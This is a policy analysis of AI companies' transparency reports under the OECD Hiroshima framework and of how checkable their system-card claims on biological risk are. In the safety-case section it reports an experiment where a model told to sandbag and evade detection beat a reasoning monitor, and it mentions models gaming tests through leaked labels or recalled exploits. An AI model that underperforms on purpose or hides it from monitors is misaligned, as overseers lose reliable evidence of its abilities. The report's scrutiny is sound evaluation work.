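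The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven parts, which cover identifying risks, managing them (including information security), public reporting, governance, labels for AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. Almost every question takes open text of any length. Only one, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, asks for just a yes or no. Another 17 begin with a part that a company could answer in one word, usually starting "Does your organization", though several go on to ask "If so, how?" or request examples. No question asks for a test score or the date of a test.

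The HAIP reporting form consists mostly of narrative answers on set topics. At the end, the organisation ticks a single box to confirm that all its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the form takes three to four hours to fill in.

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff confirm only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so a one-sentence answer with a working link passes. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but somebody else would usually have to discover the problem first.

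This arrangement is useful for studying format because every company received the same form and faced the same mild penalty, with no legal duty and no outside checking. These conditions therefore can't explain why one company's answers are more informative than another's.

### Four companies, two questions

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is 10 pages long. Reports with the same title from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft are 28, 30 and 60 pages long. All four companies filed in April 2025. The table compares what they wrote about testing models before release and protecting model weights, and how they answered a sub-question on how often they review their security.

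| Company | Testing before release | Protecting model weights | Security reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refers readers to a section of its website | Refers readers to its website | Same reference |
| Google | Describes several red teams and types of risk; names no model it tested | Keeps models on Google's own infrastructure, with central security teams | "Routine" evaluations and audits |
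| OpenAI | Gives the number of outside testers for its GPT-4o model; links to two system cards | Restricts access to people whose roles require it; uses encryption and monitoring | Independent audit at least once a year |
| Microsoft | Explains which team tests which products; describes its testing tools | Encrypts weights in storage and in transit; limits staff access | At least once a year |

On testing, OpenAI does best on the five questions from the start of this report. It states that "more than 100 external red teamers", who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. This is a specific claim about a named system that someone who took part could dispute. OpenAI also links to its system card for another model, o1, and writes that the card covers tests by METR and Apollo, two outside organisations that evaluate AI models. However, the number of red teamers only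 measures effort, and OpenAI doesn't indicate how many serious faults the red teamers found. GPT-4o was also an old example by then, since OpenAI's list of system cards in the same report includes the newer GPT-4.5.

Microsoft says that product teams test their own ordinary products by attacking them, while a central red team, independent of the product teams, tests the high-risk ones. An outsider can't check this without knowing which products Microsoft classed as high-risk, and Microsoft names none in its answer. The most exact figure in the answer is that PyRIT, a testing tool Microsoft gives away, had more than 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can look that up, but it shows only that developers like the tool.

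Google's answer on testing lists the risks it looks for, such as hacking, harm to children and persuasion. In a later answer, Google says that outside groups designed their own tests for its Gemini 1.5 model, some working full-time and others one or two days a week. Google does not name the groups in that answer or give their results.

The answers about weights are harder to check. Microsoft's claim that it encrypts its weights is specific enough for a former employee to contradict, but the public has no way to check it. OpenAI's annual audit would be better evidence if the company named the auditor or published the conclusions. Google writes that its processes give all its development work "the strongest security and privacy guarantees", which is hard to verify, like the claim by Grossman's doctor to be the best in the world.

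Anthropic's report is unusual because 36 of its 39 answers refer the reader, wholly or partly, to the company's Transparency Hub, a section of its website. The hub may well contain better evidence than the other companies' paragraphs. But Anthropic can edit it at any time, so the links don't preserve what the company was claiming in April 2025. Someone who wanted to hold the company to an answer a year later would need an archived copy of the page.

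The reports also show how standard wording spreads. Anthropic and Google both describe an agreement among Frontier Model Forum members to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI", and Microsoft's wording is almost the same. The companies probably drew on a common announcement. The shared wording is not boilerplate, though, because it refers to a specific agreement that each company either signed or didn't.

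OpenAI's answer on identifying risks comes closer to boilerplate. The company promises a "multi-faceted approach" to risks across the life of a system, "including before deployment and placement on the market". The second phrase repeats wording from a question in the pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024). That wording does not appear in the question OpenAI was answering in 2025, so the company had probably reused an earlier draft.

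### Did the questions cause the thin answers?

The fullest outside study of the first round is from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages. A third relied heavily on links, and about a third referred readers to the company's earlier answers instead of answering each question in full.

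In their answers, companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave numbers such as error rates or benchmark scores. Most also failed to separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or piloting.

OpenAI's report has two examples of this last problem. Its list of standards that its risk programmes "align with" includes ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which OpenAI describes as "under review for future alignment". A reader counting standards could easily include this one, even though OpenAI had not yet adopted it. In its answer on security, OpenAI also writes that it has "published six key measures" for protecting AI infrastructure, but it doesn't make clear which of the six were in place.

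Bogen and colleagues blame the thin answers partly on the companies and partly on the questions. In their view, too many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" without drawing out what the company actually does.

Some of the answers fit this explanation very well. All four companies answered "yes" to the question about incident reports, so their replies don't distinguish them. Only Google added an explanation, in a separate comments box. Another question was whether companies provide information about the sources of their training data. Google's one-sentence reply, that readers could find it in its model cards and technical reports, answers the question as written.

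The form of a question did not always determine how detailed the answer was. Asked "Does your organization use international technical standards" for managing AI risk, Google replied that Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In answer to another "Does your organization" question about standards, Microsoft reported that two of its Copilot products had received the same certification in early 2025. These claims are among the easiest to check in the four reports, because they name the products and the standard, and an outside body issues the certificate. The question on testing begins "Describe how", so a simple yes would not answer it, but Anthropic responded with a reference to its website.

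Bogen and colleagues' privacy example also gives their explanation only partial support. They found that companies tended to write that they had privacy policies without giving much detail about them. One of the privacy questions does begin "Does your organization disclose privacy policies", but another is "How does your organization protect privacy?" The wording of the second question doesn't explain a vague answer to it.

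The topic of a question seems to affect the length of the answer at least as much as the question's format does. Companies wrote at length about certificates and memberships, which make them look good, and briefly about training data, where disclosure can attract lawsuits and help competitors. A yes/no question lets a company stop after one sentence, but the company can still write more when it has something to show off.

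Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the companies facing the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, relying on documents they had already published. Smaller organisations with fewer documents to link to tended to answer in the form itself. Both groups had the same questions, so the wording of the questions can't explain the difference.

The OECD's rule for accepting answers probably matters too. An answer as vague as "text generation", which loses a point in the Transparency Index, would go straight onto the OECD's website. Better questions might help, but a company that prefers to be vague can still answer them vaguely if nobody sends its answers back.

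A survey from the same year illustrates what narrower questions can achieve. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the AI Safety Index, asked companies about their dealings with outside testers and gave them set options with room for comments. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that testers needed prior approval to publish results from the testing period, and that it had "the final say" over what went into its system cards. In its HAIP report, OpenAI says only that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", without saying who decides what is relevant.

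This comparison also can't isolate the effect of wording, because the institute was gathering material to grade companies, and a company that expects a grade may take more care to be complete. Still, the survey listed each possible arrangement, including the unflattering ones, so readers could have seen if a company ignored them.

Even a yes/no question can make silence more noticeable. The HAIP form includes one about programmes for detecting insider threats, which companies have little reason to advertise. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each confirmed they have a dedicated team, and Microsoft named its team. None offered proof, but a company without such a team would have had to admit it, avoid the question or lie.

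Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors now works for Amazon's cloud business. The study still criticises large companies' answers, and readers can check many of its points against the companies' reports.

### Flexible answers and fair comparisons

A common questionnaire is meant partly to let readers compare companies, but the first round of answers was hard to compare. Of the 24 submissions in the Brookings study, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers, which put AI systems to use. The rest combined roles or took another approach.

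Comparing the reports in pairs gives a rough measure of the problem. The 24 reports form 276 pairs. In 123 of them (45%), both reports have the same scope. Only 43 pairs (16%) consist of two reports written purely from a developer's point of view or two written purely from a deployer's. For most pairs, a reader who sees that one company describes more testing than the other can't be sure that both are describing the same kind of thing.

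The variety came partly from who took part. Besides the large AI developers, the first round included telecoms operators, a consultancy with fewer than ten employees and a preparatory school in South Korea. TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A form that required figures, such as the number of people with access to model weights, would have produced many meaningless zeros, like those Wang and colleagues gave to signatories without their own models.

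*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito for the OECD, analysed the first 20 submissions. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, it found that larger developers tend to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrate on specific risks and inform clients directly through contracts. This may reflect a difference in practice or in what each group chose to report, since a small supplier that tells its clients about risks privately has less reason to repeat the information in public. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also for MLex, attributed the variation among the reports partly to the "unstructured nature of the reporting tool".

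The OECD (2025) announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. This overstated the evidence, because the analysis drew on companies' reports about themselves, which the OECD had not verified. It could support only the claim that developers *report* taking such steps. When an official body summarises unverified disclosures, the companies' claims can look like official findings.

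For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 participants, seven of them Japanese and four American. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and most interviewees had written their company's report. Many found the purpose of some questions unclear and didn't know how much detail to give. Some suggested a word or page limit because the longest reports were hard to read.

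Some interviewees were writing for governments or international bodies, others for business customers, the general public or their own colleagues. An engineer at a customer's firm wants to know how a supplier tests its models, while a student looking for a job may want a plain account of the company's values. Ema and colleagues recommend keeping one questionnaire for everyone and having each company state at the top which audience it is addressing.

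Some interviewees defended the form's vagueness. Its broad definition of "advanced AI systems" let organisations report on small language models, AI agents and other developments that a tighter definition might have excluded. Flexibility also has an internal benefit, since interviewees often found that preparing a report made departments talk to one another and agree on who was responsible for what. A company could gain this benefit even if its report told the public very little.

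Ranking caused the strongest disagreement. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and several of them objected strongly. The researchers came to share much of this concern. They argue that crude scores would discourage companies from taking part and lead the rest to write for the score. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They would treat a HAIP report as "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to other schemes.

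Companies have an interest in asking not to be ranked, especially those that give vague answers. The Transparency Index gives some support to both sides of the dispute over ranking, since companies disclosed more after its first ranking, but only half as many companies prepared reports in 2025 as in 2024. HAIP, which has no ranking, went from 25 reports in its first round to 35 in 2026. The two schemes differ in too many other ways to show that ranking caused the difference in participation. For example, HAIP accepted a report from a preparatory school, which the Transparency Index would not have done.

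### A more structured second version

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and "more structured", with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. It distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each organisation can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, and links to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI so that organisations can name the tools they use.

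Sorting organisations by role should make it easier to keep a questionnaire flexible and its answers comparable. Model developers can answer questions about weights that deployers can skip, and neither has to guess which role to answer for. Bogen and colleagues had recommended this kind of guidance, along with a mix of structured and open questions.

Besides structure, they recommended quantitative measures, sample answers, a clear separation of current practice from plans, and details of any independent audit, including who carried it out, when, and what they found. None of the main changes the OECD announced requires companies to supply a test result, a dated record or an auditor's name. The change that comes closest to providing evidence is a link to a catalogued tool. An outsider can use it to find out what the tool measures, but not whether the company ran it, on which model, or with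 what result.

A more structured form can make answers easier to compare without making them easier to check. Suppose a form offered three options for how often a company reviews its security: every quarter, every year, or less often. OpenAI and Microsoft would probably tick "every year", and Google would have to choose an option instead of writing "routine". Each answer would still be a checkbox attestation. To collect structured evidence, the form would also have to ask for the date of the last review, who did it, and a document confirming it.

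The OECD doesn't check the substance of the reports either. Its current list of reports carries a disclaimer that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their contents before publication. A listing is not an endorsement or a certification that a company follows the code of conduct.

The launch announcement named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form. By the end of November 2026, only about 20 of them appeared on the OECD's list with a report from that year. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that didn't. They hadn't necessarily broken their pledge, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and had encouraged but not required submission by 1 September.

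Participation grew, and 19 of the 35 reports published in 2026 came from newcomers, such as the AI developer Cohere and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The simpler form may have helped, but encouragement from the government holding the G7 presidency may have brought in as many organisations. Ten of the newcomers are listed as French, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's presidency. The first round had no reports from France and many from Japan, and the process had begun under Japan's presidency.

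Some large developers have not taken part. Meta was one of 17 organisations that helped develop the first version, but it appears in neither round. A public list makes such absences easy to notice, although a voluntary scheme can do little about them.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again in 2026, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Comparing each organisation's two reports is a better test of the format than comparing different companies. Reporting was still voluntary and the OECD still didn't verify the answers, so if the same company gave more dates, named more systems or linked less often to its own website, the new form would be a likely cause, though companies also had another year to develop their practices and, in some places, new disclosure laws to prepare for. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, and could make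 this comparison for every organisation that filed twice.

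## Do the reports published with AI models contain evidence that readers can test?

Google and OpenAI answered parts of the HAIP questionnaire by pointing to their system cards or model cards, the reports they publish with their models. The common format for these cards dates from 2019, before today's general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer format, notes that the original template covered ethical considerations but had no dedicated structure for safety tests or risk assessments. Companies had to decide for themselves how to report these, and their cards now differ widely.

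One of the longest reports is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. It has more than 200 pages, including about 30 on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, 14 on hacking, 49 on whether the model behaves as its makers intend, 27 on the model's welfare and 40 on its general abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later in September, is a long web page that covers many of the same topics and adds chapters on health advice and factual errors. Google describes its *Model cards* as "simple, structured overviews".

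### Three claims about dangerous abilities

Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI similarly claims that Astra is below the "Critical" level for biology. At that level, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering cycle without human help.

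| | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Ratings by experts; a team planning exercise; two computer tasks in biological design | Four tasks in predicting how proteins and viruses behave |
| Sample | Eight attempts at designing RNA, against 57 people; 1,000 virus shells; five teams | 1,100 virus shells; about half of 411 protein variants; three bat coronaviruses and 35 animal proteins; a 30-day evolution experiment |
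| Danger level | Numbers for the computer tasks; the company's judgement for the claim as a whole | A number for each task |
| Result | Above the first danger level on both computer tasks | Below the danger level on all four |
| Version tested | Final version for the computer tasks; mostly an earlier one, without safeguards, for the experts | Astra, plus a version trained not to refuse for three of the tasks |
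| Withheld | The RNA and virus-shell sequences; experts' full conversations with the model | The laboratory data behind at least three of the tasks |

The scores Anthropic reported would be alarming on their own. In the RNA task, the model had to study a set of measured sequences and design better ones. It scored above the 75th percentile of the 57 people, whom the task's makers had drawn from the top of the US job market for this kind of work. Anthropic had defined that as a "notable" result. The model also beat the benchmark for predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly.

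Anthropic based its reassuring conclusion on what people reported after working with the model. Experts rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Anthropic describes the ratings of three chemists, two of whom compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it 4. The experts complained that it had few new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings.

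These are sensible reasons, but an outsider would struggle to show that they were wrong, because Anthropic doesn't state how good the model's judgement would have to be to substitute for an expert's. One result even counts against them. In the planning exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise, but says the specialists kept a modest advantage. Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is relevant because the CB-2 threshold concerns the replacement of scarce expertise. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends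 that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

OpenAI does give a numeric danger level for its own virus-shell task. It set the level at a rank correlation of 0.600, where 1 would mean that the model put every sequence in the right order. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as the company's previous model. Readers can see that this is below the danger level, and anyone with the data and the model could dispute the score.

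It is less clear why 0.600 is the right number. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary, says that three of them were difficult to set, and bases those three on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't say whether it set the thresholds before seeing Astra's scores, or what it would have concluded if Astra had crossed one threshold but not the other three.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) takes a third approach. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google claims that the model has reached the alert threshold for hacking, an early-warning line set below the critical capability level, but not the critical level itself. This gives readers a definite verdict on a named model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to separate safety reports for the evidence, including the full results that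 the cards summarise.

One of these is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers 3.1 Pro's predecessor. In it, Google admits that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". To check the claim about 3.1 Pro, a reader would have to find out which tests in the older report Google repeated on the newer model.

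### What a reader could repeat

The public could reproduce very little of the evidence behind the two biological claims. The decisive tests use unpublished data, and the versions of the models without safeguards are not publicly available. Readers have to trust the companies about the scores, the grading and the choice of experts.

A good reason to keep tests private is that AI models learn from the internet, so a model may have seen a published test and its answers. OpenAI reports a clear case with ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that to break in. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, withholds the solutions to its private tests even from the companies whose models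 it assesses. It gives them only summary statistics, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

A test that outsiders can easily repeat may still be poor evidence of a model's abilities. OpenAI is retiring a task in which Astra designed DNA sequences to bind to certain proteins and competed with Ledidi, another design method. Astra won 11.27% of the 550 contests, far below the danger level of 90%. Ledidi and the problem sets are public, so this may be the easiest biological result in the card for an outsider to reproduce. But another AI model judges the contests, and OpenAI worries that a future model could score well by copying that judge's mistakes. The replacement tests use unpublished laboratory measurements, which are better evidence of biological skill but harder for outsiders to check.

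Even a reader who had the questions would need to know how the company counted refusals. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the danger level of 80%. Because Astra had refused many of the questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted refusals as correct answers. That score was 90%, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. OpenAI published both scores and used the higher one, which is the cautious choice.

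When readers can't repeat a test, they can compare the company's account with somebody else's. SecureBio tested Astra before release, and OpenAI's card includes the results. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio published its own report, which states that SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026 and that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the tests. A company would find it hard to misrepresent results that the tester has published separately.

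### Two counts of checkable claims

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how often public documents support the claims in them. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many companies' models. Mahule used a three-point scale from unsubstantiated to well supported and aligned it with OECD principles.

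| Grade | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

Safety claims were the least verifiable kind. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of all claims that were well supported. This is about the range one gets by treating the 412 claims as independent. Claims from the same card are probably similar, since a careful author is careful throughout, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

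These percentages are weak evidence about the leading companies. Authors on Hugging Face include students and small firms with no safety team, and many of their cards accompany minor variants of other people's models. The HELM reports come from outside testers, not the developers. As with the zeros in the White House study, a low grade doesn't mean a claim is false.

*From Claim to Check* covers companies more relevant to this report. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and assessed whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. This was possible for 21% of the claims, or about 13. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and no access to what a checker would need. The audit is small, and Chaudhury presents it as a proof of concept. Its result is not directly comparable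 with Mahule's 38.1%, because a document can support a claim well on paper without giving readers the means to rerun the test.

### Scoring a card with STREAM

STREAM, the checklist described at the start for reporting chemical and biological tests, allows a more detailed assessment. McCaslin and colleagues sort its 28 criteria into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and scored, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing.

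One criterion covers the number of questions in a test. A report on a hypothetical model, M-4, that mentions "200 questions" would earn a full point if those were the whole test, but only half a point if the company had picked them from a longer one. To earn the other half, the company would have to give the original number and explain how it chose the 200. This stops a company from quietly leaving out the questions on which its model looked most dangerous.

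McCaslin and colleagues give a company credit only for details in the report itself, not for those in other documents, even public ones, because important facts get lost when readers have to assemble them. Under that rule, Google would lose points for putting full results elsewhere.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025. Most of the tests were scored separately by two researchers. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met, at least in part, at most 11 of the 23 applicable criteria for any one test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another, so quality varied within the same report.

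The companies did much better collectively than individually. Each of 16 criteria was fully or partly met by at least one report, which suggests that each company could improve considerably by copying the others. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. For example, none gave a sample question or said what results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

A missing detail can hide a model's improvement over its predecessor. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, which requires every correct answer and no wrong ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report had come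 out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored advice. OpenAI's 2026 card for Astra uses the harder version.

All three authors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could score the same reports differently. Three reports from one season also don't show what companies do now, and some practices seem to have improved. The Astra card gives numerical danger levels and the number of human experts behind several of its comparisons.

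Rankings can differ greatly when the grading covers more topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes an automated system for scoring model documentation, with safety tests and critical risks making up 45% of the score. The system graded 50 models for less than $3 in total. Models from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other providers scored below 60%. In the same month, xAI came near the bottom of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much besides safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* also reports 947 different section titles in the documents examined, including 97 for information on how to use a model. When every company puts a safety test under a different title, a person or program looking for it can easily miss it.

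### From test results to a safety case

A list of test results leaves the reader to work out why the results would show that a model is safe to release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Like the M-4 example at the start, it states the steps from the evidence to the conclusion.

The table arranges part of OpenAI's reasoning about Astra in this way. The top claim is that experts could not use Astra to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

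| Step in the argument | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A model that could do this would be good at biological design | OpenAI's hypothesis about what holds attackers back | An expert might already have the design skills and need only ideas |
| The four tasks measure design ability | They use real laboratory data on proteins and viruses | They ask for predictions, and OpenAI calls them proxies |
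| Scores below the danger levels show that the ability is missing | Astra scored below all four | The danger levels are preliminary |
| The scores show the best that Astra can do | OpenAI tried different methods of getting good answers, and a version that doesn't refuse | Astra might underperform on purpose |

Evidence against the last step appears elsewhere in the same card, in the chapter on monitoring. OpenAI reports that when it told Astra to do badly on a public test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all of the previous model's. OpenAI writes that if a model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

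These experiments show what Astra can do when told to. They don't show that it held back on the biology tasks, and OpenAI reports that Astra generally respects restrictions better than its predecessor. But someone who reads only the next chapter, which contains the biology scores, will see a warning that scores are a lower bound without the strongest reason to take it seriously. In a safety case, the author would have to present the assumption alongside the evidence against it.

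Writing out the steps also shows that the two companies defend similar conclusions differently. OpenAI argues that Astra is not good enough at biological design. Anthropic can't argue this about Mythos 5.1, which passed its first benchmark on both design tasks, so it argues that the model lacks originality and judgement. If attackers are held back mainly by a lack of design skill, Anthropic's case looks weaker, but if they mainly lack original ideas, OpenAI's tests measure the wrong thing.

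A company can also write a safety case and keep it private. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's rules require an internal body to approve a documented safety case before the company releases a model widely. Unless Google publishes the case, outsiders learn only that Google approved it.

### Can a long report hide what matters?

More detail gives readers more to check, but few people can read several hundred pages each time a company releases a model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post on Anthropic's June system card by someone who reads these cards regularly, remarks that at 319 pages you have to skip over various things. The follow-up post on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, concentrates on what changed. This is a reasonable way to keep up, but a weakness that persists from one card to the next may stop getting attention.

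Reading only the summary of a chapter can mislead even a careful reader. Anthropic states in the summary of its chapter on catastrophic risks that "all the evaluations in this section" used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier version, which the experts also mostly used, and that some of the weaknesses they found may be more pronounced in that version. This qualification is important because those weaknesses are the main reason for the claim that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic says that it slightly lowers its confidence.

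Companies also choose which tests to keep. OpenAI is retiring two of its biology tests and considering dropping two more that may have become too easy. Anthropic no longer runs its automated tests of AI research skills, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also plans to drop a test of designing DNA that gets past suppliers' checks on orders, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. These are good reasons, and both companies reported final results for the biology tests they are dropping. But readers can no longer follow one measurement over several years, and the company decides when that happens.

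Results are even harder to compare between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both used virus-shell tasks from the same firm, Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI gave its model 5,000 labelled examples and access to web search, while Anthropic gave its model neither in the condition that determined the result. The companies also used different scoring methods, so readers can't tell from these results which model is better at the task. Anthropic's threshold for danger was beating ESM-2, a free protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did so. OpenAI set its threshold at about twice ESM-2's score, and Astra fell short. Astra did beat ESM-2 (0.528 against 0.288), so it would have met the threshold if OpenAI had used Anthropic's.

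Results on the Virology Capabilities Test look more comparable, since both companies cite the same average of 22.1% for human experts. Anthropic uses that average as its danger level, whereas OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Astra scored 56% in OpenAI's tests, or 63% with refusals counted as correct answers, and 58% in SecureBio's tests, which left out the questions it refused. Both models are far above either danger level, but which one scores higher depends on how the tester treats refusals.

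Adding up how much a company has disclosed won't solve these problems, because the total, like a STREAM score, measures only the reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for combining published test results, warns that developers could present a high score as proof of good testing, which critics call "safetywashing". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain when a model's card, usage policy and licence all have to agree. That would expose contradictions about what a model is for, but readers can't tell from a usage policy whether a company left out an unfavourable test.

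When Google published a brief model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, critics objected to how little it contained. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". One critic replied that specially adapted versions of a model can behave very differently from the original, and might get no separate results under this policy.

A brief card would also probably leave out details that help outsiders judge a test. In one of the tests it is retiring, OpenAI hid from the model how many of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The number was always one, and some pre-release versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". Astra scored 0%, so the leak didn't inflate the final result, and a company trying to save space could easily have left the leak out.

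## Can outsiders tell when an AI company departs from its own published framework?

Outsiders can tell whether an AI company has broken its safety framework when the wording is clear enough to compare with what the company did. Disputes over alleged breaches therefore test how well the framework was written. Several accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the group's cases from 2025 and early 2026, with the companies' replies. Gallagher wants tougher rules and isn't neutral, but gives enough detail for readers to disagree.

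### Disputes over xAI, Google and OpenAI

xAI promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed in August, six months late. Because the pledge had a date, anyone could see the delay. The only thing left to argue about is whether a draft full of placeholders counts as a framework.

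In the August version of its framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of models' honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding models do. Nobody disputes the score, so the disagreement is only about which models the limit covered, and a list of exemptions in the framework would have settled it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. One score can't show that xAI was aiming for the limit, but a fixed limit gives a company little reason to do much better.

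Whether Google departed from its framework depends on the meaning of "material". Google commits in the framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations". A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model, and that for seven days the public was using it with published evaluations that covered only its predecessor.

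A score 2.7 times as high is a material increase by most people's standards. That still doesn't establish a breach, because the quoted commitment is to carry out evaluations, and Google says it did. To check, an outsider would need to know when Google ran them and on which model. Google's policy was to publish one full safety report per model family, so readers at least had reason to expect that new versions might arrive without one.

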